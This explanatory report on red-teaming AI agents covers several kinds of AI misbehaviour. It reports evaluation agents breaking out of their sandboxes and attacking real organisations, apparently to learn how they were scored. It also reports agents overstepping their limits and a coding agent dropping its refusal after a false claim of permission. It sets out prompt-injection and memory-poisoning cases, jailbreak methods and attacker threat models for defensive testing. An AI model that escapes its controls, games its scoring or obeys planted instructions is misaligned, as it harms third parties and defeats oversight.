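Majumdar and colleagues want work at each of the two levels to guide work at the other. If the designers decide that the assistant will read mail from strangers, the model's testers should try hidden instructions. If the model obeys 2% of them, the designers should reconsider every way data can leave. This seems sensible, and it would probably have caught Product B's problem while it was still easy to fix.

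The proposal is less convincing as a definition of red teaming. Engineers and auditors already check backups, failed updates and falling performance under other names, and a red team that did all of this could have little time left for attacks. Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but do not test whether teams using it find more failures. They also acknowledge that it requires a lot of coordination, that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave unpredictably, and that suitable tools still need to be developed.

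### The case for continuing to test models

A jailbreak that works on a model may also work in many of the products that use it, and each product's team could waste time rediscovering it. The model's developer is also in the best position to reduce the problem at its source. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models through what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, in which a red team attacks, the developers make changes, and the red team attacks again. Every product that adopts the improved model then benefits.

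Because these flaws can spread, Majumdar and colleagues support a shared reporting system. A company could subscribe to reports about a particular model, so that Meta, for example, would hear about flaws others had found in Llama 3.3. The makers of products that use the model would need the same information so they could check whether their own filters and permissions limited the flaw's effects.

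Dangerous knowledge is another reason to test the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models generally know more about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that can give expert help with a poison is still dangerous when its developer sells it as an email assistant. A filter in one product may block the answer, but the person asking can try another product built on the same model with a weaker filter. The team thinks a small model with only rudimentary knowledge may not need this test.

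An attacker can also build his own application. In one operation, Microsoft's team jailbroke an advanced language model, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced a working demonstration of an automated telephone-style scam, though the team did not measure how many people would fall for it. Carefully setting permissions in someone else's email assistant would not prevent such a scam, because the scammer chooses the permissions in his own system.

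Developers can't always remove the flaws that testers find in a model. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied inputs that fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress against them, whereas programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small change to the code. They still oppose treating AI flaws separately from ordinary software flaws, because an attacker will combine the two. They therefore disagree with people who conclude that AI needs its own disclosure centres, reward schemes for reporting flaws, and red teams that concentrate on problems unique to AI. But they accept that teams should report some model weaknesses as lasting classes of problem, and that developers should surround the model with other defences.

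Defences outside the model, such as a product's filters, accounts and display, are of little use once a developer has released the model for anyone to download. An attacker can run a private copy without them, and the developer can't repair copies that other people already have. Tests before release are therefore the last chance to find a dangerous capability while the developer can still withhold the model.

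## What is tested when the application is an agent?

An agent can send a reply, accept an invitation or delete a message on its own, so a red team has to test what it does as well as what it writes. A harmful action may not look like a malfunction. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* points out that a system with overly broad permissions or unclear limits can be "working as designed" while it takes steps a person would probably not approve.

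### The parts of an agent

An agent's tools let it take in outside material and act on the world. A browser shows it pages that strangers wrote, and a mail tool sends messages to strangers. Testers have to consider what harm each tool could do if used at the wrong moment, even if it works correctly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden instruction that makes an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read. Marking an email as read is usually harmless, but here it could cause the user to miss the deadline and lose money.

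Stored memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues tested this at Microsoft with an email assistant that decided for itself what to remember. They first sent a hostile email asking the assistant to forward future correspondence about the company's code to an outsider. They then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which concerned the code and needed a reply.

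The attack succeeded in four of ten trials. In the other six, the assistant replied without checking its memory. When the researchers changed its instructions to encourage checking, the success rate rose to over 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated mail correctly, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Ten trials on one assistant can't give a precise rate, but the results show that making an agent use its memory more reliably can also make a poisoned memory more dangerous. They also show why testers have to keep testing an agent after it has processed the hostile email.

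An agent often works through a delegated account, acting with its user's identity and permissions. If it sends an email, the mail server receives a valid login and may be unable to determine whether the user wanted the email sent. Bryan and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity, so that a company can limit its permissions and see in the logs which agent did what. Testers can then check for permissions the job doesn't require. For example, an assistant that finds free meeting times has to read the calendar but doesn't need to delete it.

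Third-party extensions add text as well as software to an agent. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. The model reads a written description of each tool, so a dishonest supplier can put instructions in the description without changing any code. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* counts 99 flaws in MCP-related software that were added to the public CVE catalogue in 2025. It also describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, whose marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. Some posed as trading bots and stole passwords. These counts are evidence that the problem is real, but they don't measure how many people were harmed.

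Agents can also take input from other agents. A travel-booking agent might act on orders that appear to come from a calendar agent without checking that they do. Bryan and colleagues imagine an attack on a group of agents that decides by vote, in which the attacker adds ten agents that always vote the same way.

Some of their other examples involve no attacker. An agent adding entries to a database runs short of space, so it deletes all the old entries. Another manages calendars for a worldwide company and favours staff in the United States, leaving colleagues elsewhere with worse working hours. A team that imitated only attackers could miss both problems.

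### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a company asks its red team to test an email agent. The agent can read emails and calendar entries, mark emails as read, send messages and keep notes in memory.

The red team begins by listing everything the agent can read and do. It records who can add text to each source and whose account the agent uses for each action. It takes this information from the running product where possible, because the design documents may be out of date.

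Next, the team chooses a harmful outcome, in this case the missed contract deadline. It decides in advance that the attack will count as a success if the agent marks the deadline email as read and leaves it out of the summary. If the team decided this after seeing the results, it would be tempted to count near misses.

The team then picks an input that an outsider controls, in this case an incoming email, and puts the hostile text only there. Dziemian and colleagues built their test scenarios in much the same way. Each scenario had an ordinary user task, one place for the hostile text, a harmful action and detailed criteria for success. They put the hostile text where an attacker plausibly could, such as in a product review, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page.

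The trials take place in a simulated environment, with an invented mailbox and tools that send nothing to the outside world. In some of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a language model made up the tools' responses, while in others the researchers had prepared them. For agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, the researchers built small websites. The red team repeats each attack many times, because attacks that had worked in Dziemian and colleagues' study often failed when rerun on the same model. It also resets the mailbox and the agent's memory before each trial so that one attack doesn't affect the next.

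After each trial, the team checks the log of actions as well as the reply. Suppose it runs 200 trials and the agent marks the deadline email as read in 12 of them. In nine of those 12, the summary doesn't indicate this. In five other trials, the agent claims to have marked the email as read but hasn't. A tester who read only the replies would count eight failures, including five that never happened, and would miss the nine unreported ones, which matter most.

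Dziemian and colleagues used both kinds of check in 32 of their 41 scenarios. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model graded the final reply, including whether it concealed the attack. The program's check is more dependable. To pass, a reply had to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion. The researchers based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

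The report to the developers describes the hostile email, the version of the agent, its instructions and permissions, and the number of trials. It also gives the share of trials in which the agent took the harmful action (6%) and the share in which it both took the action and hid it (4.5%). It should also suggest a fix, such as removing the agent's permission to mark messages as read. The team then repeats the trials on the fixed agent, using both the original email and new versions of it.

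### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

A team that has to choose which harmful outcomes to test for can easily keep choosing those it already knows. Microsoft's red team published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team started with failures from its own tests, then refined the list with colleagues across the company and outside developers.

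The list divides 27 failures into safety and security failures, and separates those unique to agents from older ones that agents make more likely or more serious. One agent impersonating another is a new security failure. Indirect prompt injection is an older one, but Bryan and colleagues think it is potentially the most significant of all because it can lead to so many others. The safety failures include the loss of knowledge within an organisation. For example, an organisation that leaves its bookkeeping to an agent may have nobody left who remembers how to do the work when the agent's supplier goes out of business.

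Microsoft describes this first version as largely forward-looking. In June 2026 it published a revision that drew on a year of tests on deployed agents and added seven failures. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Added failure | What goes wrong | Example with an email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | A calendar plugin's description tells the agent to copy invitations to a stranger |
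| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task give the agent a different aim | The agent still sorts the mail, but in a way that buries complaints about one supplier |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | One agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and another accepts the claim | A booking agent poses as the finance department's agent and receives bank details |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | A screen contains instructions that the agent reads but people don't notice | A web page includes text too small for the user to see |
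| Session context contamination | Information from early in a session biases later decisions, although no single step looks dangerous | Several friendly emails make a false supplier seem familiar before its invoice arrives |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A connected tool exploits the trust that the connection standard gives it | One plugin changes how the agent uses another |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or memory design | A reply to a stranger lists every tool the agent has |

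These categories overlap, so the number of findings in each would mean little. A plugin with a hostile description, for example, could count as a supply chain compromise, plugin abuse and goal hijacking at once. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a particular product, which is how Microsoft recommends using it.

The year of testing confirmed some of the first version's predictions and contradicted others. Hostile instructions in outside content were the most reliable way into an agent, and the testers often combined them with memory poisoning so that a single success could affect later sessions. Disclosure of system details mattered more than it does in a chatbot, where leaked instructions are mostly an embarrassment. Many of the most damaging attacks on agents depended on details the testers had already extracted, often just by asking. Human approval steps also failed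 in Microsoft's tests.

Microsoft's summary rates how common each failure was with phrases such as "high frequency" and gives no counts. It is therefore better evidence that these failures occur in real products than of how often they occur. Session contamination was especially hard to detect because most of the systems had no way to analyse a whole session. Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone will not reveal such contamination.

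The revision also asks companies to list every plugin, prompt template and tool description their agents use, and to fix the version of each so that a supplier can't change it without notice. Such a list would give a red team much of the information about the system that it needs at the start of an engagement.

### OWASP's Top 10 for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community that publishes free security guidance, and many companies base their security programmes on its Top 10 lists. In December 2025, it released a list of ten risks for agents. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, with reviewers from bodies including NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Most of the ten risks have a rough equivalent in Microsoft's taxonomy.

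| OWASP's risk | In plain terms | Nearest failures in Microsoft's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Outside instructions redirect the agent | Goal hijacking; indirect prompt injection |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Excessive agency; function compromise |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker exploits the agent's borrowed permissions | Incorrect permissions; inter-agent trust escalation |
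| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component is unsafe | Agentic supply chain compromise; plugin abuse |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that nobody intended it to run | Insufficient isolation |
| Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile material stays in the agent's memory | Memory poisoning; session context contamination |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | Agent impersonation |
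| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected systems | No close match |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | People trust the agent too readily | Human-in-the-loop bypass |
| Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully beyond its intended role | Agent compromise |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is shorter than Microsoft's taxonomy and concentrates on security. It illustrates most of its entries with a known incident or demonstrated attack, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack. Microsoft's taxonomy covers more harms that involve no attacker, including bias and users' emotional attachment to an agent. Two of its seven additions, visual attacks and disclosure, have no entry of their own in OWASP's ten, although a tester could fit them under broader headings. OWASP, however, gives cascading failures a separate entry, which should remind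 testers to follow a fault beyond the agent where it began.

The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it looks because Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, and his colleague Daniel Jones both sat on OWASP's expert review board. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also say that Microsoft's work refers to an earlier OWASP document. Neither list replaces the older guidance on language models, since agents inherit the weaknesses of the models they use. OWASP (2026) has since updated its separate list for language-model applications and cross-referenced it to the one for agents.

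### Two public competitions

Both lists name possible failures but don't measure how easily people can cause them. Two large public competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, give some indication. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built with 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, a user tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records.

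More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Zou and colleagues give an overall success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions instead of attempts. By their measure, direct attacks through the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect prompt injections 27.1%. The difference was larger when the goal was a forbidden action, at 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that testing an agent only through its chat window will miss much of the danger.

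The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one attempt per harmful behaviour, the attacks worked for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. Because these attacks had already worked at least once, they were much stronger than an average participant's. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

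Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition that used only indirect prompt injections. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, across 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave a final reply that hid it. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of scenario, it was 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

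An agent can have a wide range of weaknesses even if only a small share of attacks on it succeed. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Real attackers would probably succeed less often than the participants, who could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Attackers who could adapt to the agent's replies over several turns might succeed more often. Many of the researchers worked for companies whose models were in the competition, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

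The 27.1% from the earlier competition is a share of sessions, while the 0.5% to 8.5% from the later one are shares of attempts. The models and scenarios also differed, and the later competition usually required concealment. The lower figures are therefore not evidence that agents had become safer.

Attacks often worked on more than one model. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while those that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Switching an email agent to another company's model may therefore leave it open to the same attack. This is one reason Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing defences into the whole system as well as the model.

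### When the test itself can do damage

Testing an agent is riskier than testing a chatbot because an agent that fails takes an action, while a chatbot only produces text. If the simulated environment has a gap, that action could affect people who never agreed to take part. The danger is greatest in evaluations of cyber capability, where testers ask an agent to break into a computer system.

In July 2026, the isolation and monitoring of OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation failed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.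 According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and press coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations since April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. These were mainly tests of cyber capability, with models unusually good at breaking into systems, so they are poor evidence of how often an email agent would escape an ordinary test. But a misconfigured network connection could affect any test of an agent with real tools.

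Both companies responded partly by restricting which tests could go ahead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In August, according to Reuters, OpenAI paused the internal work on its Astra model that did not meet strengthened controls. Even so, in September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools.

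Gray Swan now tests the security of its own test environments. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company and outside testers try to escape from these simulated environments, and that the company monitors agents for signs that they have broken out. A person must direct each agent in its public contests, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't.

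A company testing its own email agent can take simpler precautions. It can use invented messages and accounts with no access to real data, block outside connections unless the test needs them, and have someone who can stop the run watch the logs. If the agent could reach another organisation's systems, the team needs that organisation's permission before testing starts.

Stricter isolation makes a test less realistic. EchoLeak depended on a real Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses, and a simulated copy might not have had the same flaw. A team may therefore have to test some connections in the live product, using harmless data and with the consent of whoever runs the connected service.

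## Which attackers do red teams imitate, and how much can unskilled ones do?

Once a team has a safe place to test, it has to decide which attackers to imitate. A bored teenager, a fraudster and a foreign intelligence service can all type into the same chat window, but they have different goals and will put very different amounts of effort into achieving them.

### Building a threat model

Suppose an online furniture shop has an AI assistant for customer service. The assistant reads customers' messages and photos, consults the shop's help pages and product reviews, and looks up the signed-in customer's orders. It can also refund up to $50 without staff approval.

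The red team starts with intent, because an attacker's aim determines which harm to test for. A fraudster, for example, wants refunds and gains nothing by making the assistant swear. The team then works out the attacker's access. Anyone can open the chat window, and a customer can also see his own orders. A reviewer can post text that the assistant will read while helping somebody else, and a clerk can rewrite the help pages. The team also considers the attacker's skills, such as writing software or recognising a useful error message, and his time and money, which determine when he gives up.

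Researchers who study attacks on machine learning use a similar list. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) list the usual elements as the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They object that researchers usually apply these elements only to the model and often ignore costs. Of 88 papers they reviewed from four leading security conferences, 27% did not mention economics. They argue that anyone with enough resources can eventually succeed, so the purpose of a defence is to make success more expensive.

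For example, suppose a false story about a broken lamp gets a $50 refund from a shop once in every 20 attempts, and each attempt takes ten minutes. The fraudster earns $50 for 200 minutes of work, or $15 an hour, which some people would accept. The shop then limits each account to one claim. If a new account costs $3, 20 attempts cost $60, which is more than the refund. An AI tool that wrote the messages would save him most of the 200 minutes but none of the $60. The shop can't judge the danger from the attack success rate alone, because it is 5% in every case.

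The team turns each profile into rules for its testers. The budgets in this table are illustrative.

| Actor and aim | What the tester may use | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Benign user, who wants help with an order | An ordinary account and the kinds of messages real customers send, including confused, angry or distressed ones | A false statement of the refund policy, unfair treatment or a dangerous reply |
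| Casual attacker, who wants amusement or a small discount | One account, typed messages and jailbreaks found online, for an hour and at no cost | An embarrassing reply, or a promise the shop would not make |
| Low-skill criminal, who wants easy money | Several accounts, copied methods and a commercial AI assistant, for a week and $200 | A refund for goods he never bought, or another customer's address |
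| Skilled criminal, who wants a large or lasting income | Custom software, hidden instructions in reviews and photographs, and flaws in the website, for two months and $20,000 | Theft of many customers' records, or a fraud he can repeat cheaply |
| Insider, who wants money, revenge or private information | A clerk's login, internal documents and the right to edit help pages, for a month | A harmful action that the clerk's job does not require but the system allows, or one that leaves no trace in the logs |
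| State group, which wants information about chosen people or a way into the shop's network | Everything above, plus stolen passwords and access through a supplier, for six months | The chosen person's records, or access that the shop does not notice |

The rules also restrict what testers may know. The shop could give its testers the assistant's system instructions, but a tester imitating a casual attacker should not read them. A casual attacker would first have to extract them from the assistant, and the test should also establish whether he can.

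A small shop might reasonably decide not to pay for the state-group test. It should record that decision, because it may become a bad one if the shop starts delivering to army bases.

### Customers who mean no harm

Teams can easily forget benign users because those users aren't attacking anything. To imitate one, a tester has to write as a customer would, without trying to break the system.

Microsoft's red team has tested how chatbots respond to people in distress. The testers pose as users who express depressive thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and look for replies that could make such a user's condition worse. They continue over several messages because a chatbot that responds sensibly at first might respond badly later. These tests can matter even for a furniture shop's assistant. A widow cancelling her husband's order might write that she can't see the point of going on,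 and a reply that gave only the returns policy would ignore her distress.

The same team tested an image generator for stereotypes by asking for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's sex. They generated many images and recorded whether men or women appeared in each role. They had to look for a pattern across the whole set because many bosses are men, so one picture of a male boss is not a failure.

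The furniture shop could test its refunds in the same way, by sending the assistant the same complaint 200 times, 100 under names common in one ethnic group and 100 under names common in another. If the assistant granted 70 refunds to one group and 50 to the other, no single refusal would look wrong, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

Accidental failures can also affect more people than attacks do. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and misstates the refund policy in one in every 1,000, it misleads 100 customers a month.

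### Pranksters and shared jailbreaks

A well-known case shows how little skill a casual attacker needs. In December 2023, Chris Bakke tried the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to describe each reply as a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer did not sell him the car, but it took the chatbot down.

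The following month, Ashley Beauchamp tried to trace a missing parcel through the chatbot of DPD, a British delivery company. When it couldn't help, he got it to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. The company blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of its chat service. Beauchamp started as a benign user and became a casual attacker out of frustration, so red teams should not treat the two as separate groups.

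The main harms seem to have been public mockery and the loss of the chatbot. The same tricks could do more harm when an assistant can issue refunds, because it can pay out before staff see the conversation. Such visitors are to be expected, as Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, a digest of a Fast Company profile, mentions pranksters as well as security researchers among the people who probe new AI products.

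A casual attacker doesn't have to invent a jailbreak, because other people publish theirs. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They came from 803 accounts, 632 of which (79%) had shared only one prompt. The researchers concluded that most of the people sharing prompts were amateurs. That is plausible, although one person can have several accounts, and an expert may also post only once.

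A small group of 28 accounts was much more persistent and kept improving jailbreaks over more than 100 days. The busiest account shared 36 jailbreaks. Other people could then copy in a minute a jailbreak that had taken weeks to refine, so a red team that leaves out an attack because it takes skill to invent may misjudge who will eventually use it.

Shen and colleagues also tried some of these prompts on six models, using questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, 69% with an average one and almost all with the best. These figures overstate the danger, because the questions covered legal and financial advice as well as malicious software, and the researchers counted every answer, correct or not.

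After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time. But the researchers raised the success rate of the most effective ones from 48% to 86% by changing a tenth of the words. The models they tested are now obsolete, so these rates may not apply to current products. The test is still worth copying, because rewording a published jailbreak takes almost no skill. Testers who send only the published version may mistake a block on certain phrases for a real defence.

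### The case for starting with simple attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether criminals use gradient-based attacks to evade classifiers. They worked with a security company that used machine learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector.

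The tricks were mostly crude. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Many pages combined several tricks, and one misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". The researchers thought it unlikely that the attackers had used gradient calculations, though they admitted that only the attackers could know for certain.

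The researchers examined only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so they would have missed any page it classified as safe with high confidence, including any sophisticated attack that evaded it completely. The study is good evidence that real attackers use simple tricks and that some of these tricks work, but it can't establish how rare sophisticated attacks are.

A phishing page that gets past the detector must still deceive a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed legitimate and fraudulent pages to 470 people. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw pages designed to evade detectors, including some of the real ones that Apruzzese and colleagues had found. People spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Yuan and colleagues also made their own evasive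 pages in four ways. Adding typing errors made a page easier to recognise as a fraud, while the other three changes made little difference. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than they would be at home.

For the furniture shop, this means checking whether an attack would harm the person it targets. A hidden instruction in a product review might make the assistant show customers a false refund link. If the message around the link is too garbled for anyone to click on it, the attack would defraud no one, even though it worked on the model. The team should still report it, because another attacker could improve the wording.

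A red team should report the hours and expertise behind an attack as well as the number of attempts, because the number of attempts alone doesn't show how simple the attack was. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got a perfect score. The winners sent the detectors the fewest queries, 320, but they were two specialists who finished on the 42nd day, after waiting to see how their rivals did. The runners-up sent 343. The third-placed competitor worked alone, sent 608 and finished in 12 days. The fourth-placed team sent 9,982, but it had automated its queries and probably did little work by hand.

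Starting with simple attacks makes sense because more people can carry them out and they cost little to test. An attacker who can get a refund by asking politely has no reason to spend a month on a more complex attack. Many researchers nevertheless want tests to assume the most capable attacker, since nobody can rule one out and a system should not depend on attackers' ignorance. They have a point about the worst harms. Most people who could trick the shop's assistant into a $50 refund could not steal its whole customer database, but one skilled attacker would be enough. The shop should begin with the simple attacks and fix what they reveal, while keeping part of its budget for skilled testers.

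### Criminals, insiders and state groups

A skilled criminal has to get past all the checks around the model, often without knowing what they are. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam by looking for signs of automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and only then at the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught him, so he has to try many different changes. Testers who imitate skilled criminals should face the same checks. If the furniture shop exempts the testers' accounts from its fraud controls to save time, it will learn how the assistant behaves but not whether a criminal could keep using it.

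AI has changed what these groups can do, though probably not equally. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026), Google's head of red teams, thinks that lower-tier attackers, who lack deep expertise, can now more easily get methods once limited to elite groups. Mid-tier groups used to need more people to attack more targets, and AI reduces that need. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, value speed and volume, so an occasional mistake by an AI agent does them little harm. A group that has spent months getting into one carefully chosen network has more to lose from an unpredictable agent, and Fabian expects it to hesitate to use one.

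This is an informed forecast more than a measurement. Fabian acknowledges that there is little concrete intelligence about what real attackers are building, and several of his examples are predictions. He expects models that anyone can download and modify to hack as well as the current leading models within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a shop shouldn't assume in its threat model that an AI developer's safeguards will stop attackers.

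Some groups that choose their targets carefully already seem less cautious than Fabian expects. The Tribune's *AI lowers barriers for sophisticated cyberattacks as hackers automate operations* (2026), a news agency story, summarises a misuse report that Anthropic published in September. The report describes a group, labelled GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected its tools, it could rebuild them automatically.

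Anthropic's report also claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". GTG-20006 is weak evidence for that, because a group with custom spyware and a phone-hacking kit probably wasn't made up of beginners. Anthropic can also only see how people use its own models.

An insider may need no hacking skill, since the company has given him access. A clerk at the furniture shop might ask the assistant for a former girlfriend's new address. He could also add a line to a help page telling the assistant to approve every refund for a certain brand of chair, then have his friends buy those chairs. The tester uses an ordinary clerk's account and checks whether the system blocks these actions, or at least records who did them.

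Insiders can also work for a state. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes North Koreans who use invented identities to get remote IT jobs and then misuse the access that comes with them. AI helps them maintain these identities cheaply and on a large scale. A furniture shop that tested its assistant only against outsiders would miss attacks by someone it had hired this way. In most of the uses of AI that Microsoft observed, such as writing deceptive emails or correcting malicious code, AI made the work faster, but people still chose the aims and targets.

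### Two meanings of "low-skill"

People use "low-skill attacker" to mean either someone who attacks an AI product, such as a fraudster who pesters a shop's AI assistant for refunds, or someone who uses an AI product to attack something else, such as a beginner who tells a coding agent to break into the shop's servers. The shop can test its assistant against the fraudster. The developer of the coding agent has to find out how much more the beginner can achieve with the agent than without it, which researchers call uplift.

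Several cases from 2026 suggest that AI can greatly increase what unskilled hackers can do. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that an inexperienced hacker breached 14 companies with coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents did most of the work, but he made serious mistakes. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, points out that AI does not cover up all of a beginner's errors, and there was no evidence that this hacker made any money. He lacked other skills a criminal needs, such as hiding his tracks and turning stolen access into cash.

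The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August. According to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*, two had built sophisticated software to direct their AI models. The other two had less expertise but still compromised several targets. All four used AI, mostly older models, to exploit common weaknesses quickly and on a large scale, and none relied on new techniques or unknown flaws. Good basic security might have stopped them, so these cases are poor evidence that a beginner can break into a well-defended company.

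AI can also supply judgement that an attacker lacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code in attacks on six organisations in June. Inside one victim's network, he asked which databases mattered most, and the agent ranked them. In another victim's network, the agent refused to continue because nobody had confirmed that he had permission. He started a new session and claimed to have permission, and the agent complied.

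The agent's mistakes could have hurt him too. At an Australian energy utility, it tried to change the settings of a firewall, which controls traffic in and out of a network, and the firewall became unreachable. It also left labels in some victims' systems that could have given the attack away. An expert might have noticed these errors in time, but a beginner might not have understood them.

It is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to an attack. Business Standard's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* describes a gang called Aur0ra, whose chats with a coding agent became public because the gang had left a server open. An analyst at Gambit Security, the firm that found the server, guessed that the agent made the gang 30% to 50% faster. Reuters, which reviewed some of the chats, could not establish how much the break-ins depended on the agent. A speedup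 of that size would make the gang a bigger problem, but it implies that its members already had some hacking ability without the agent.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI, contains 289 cases since January 2023. The AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, carried out part of the attack in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The last two groups together rose from 13 of 80 cases in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026 so far. Just 57 of the cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, and the compilers warn that they count only published reports.

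Published cases give a distorted picture of unskilled attackers. Investigators found Aur0ra's chats through an exposed server, and all four of CrowdStrike's groups had also left their AI systems open to the internet. Careful criminals are less likely to appear in such reports. Beginners who asked an AI for help, got nowhere and gave up are also less likely to appear, so a red team can't use the reports to work out what share of beginners succeed.

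### A trial with novices in a laboratory

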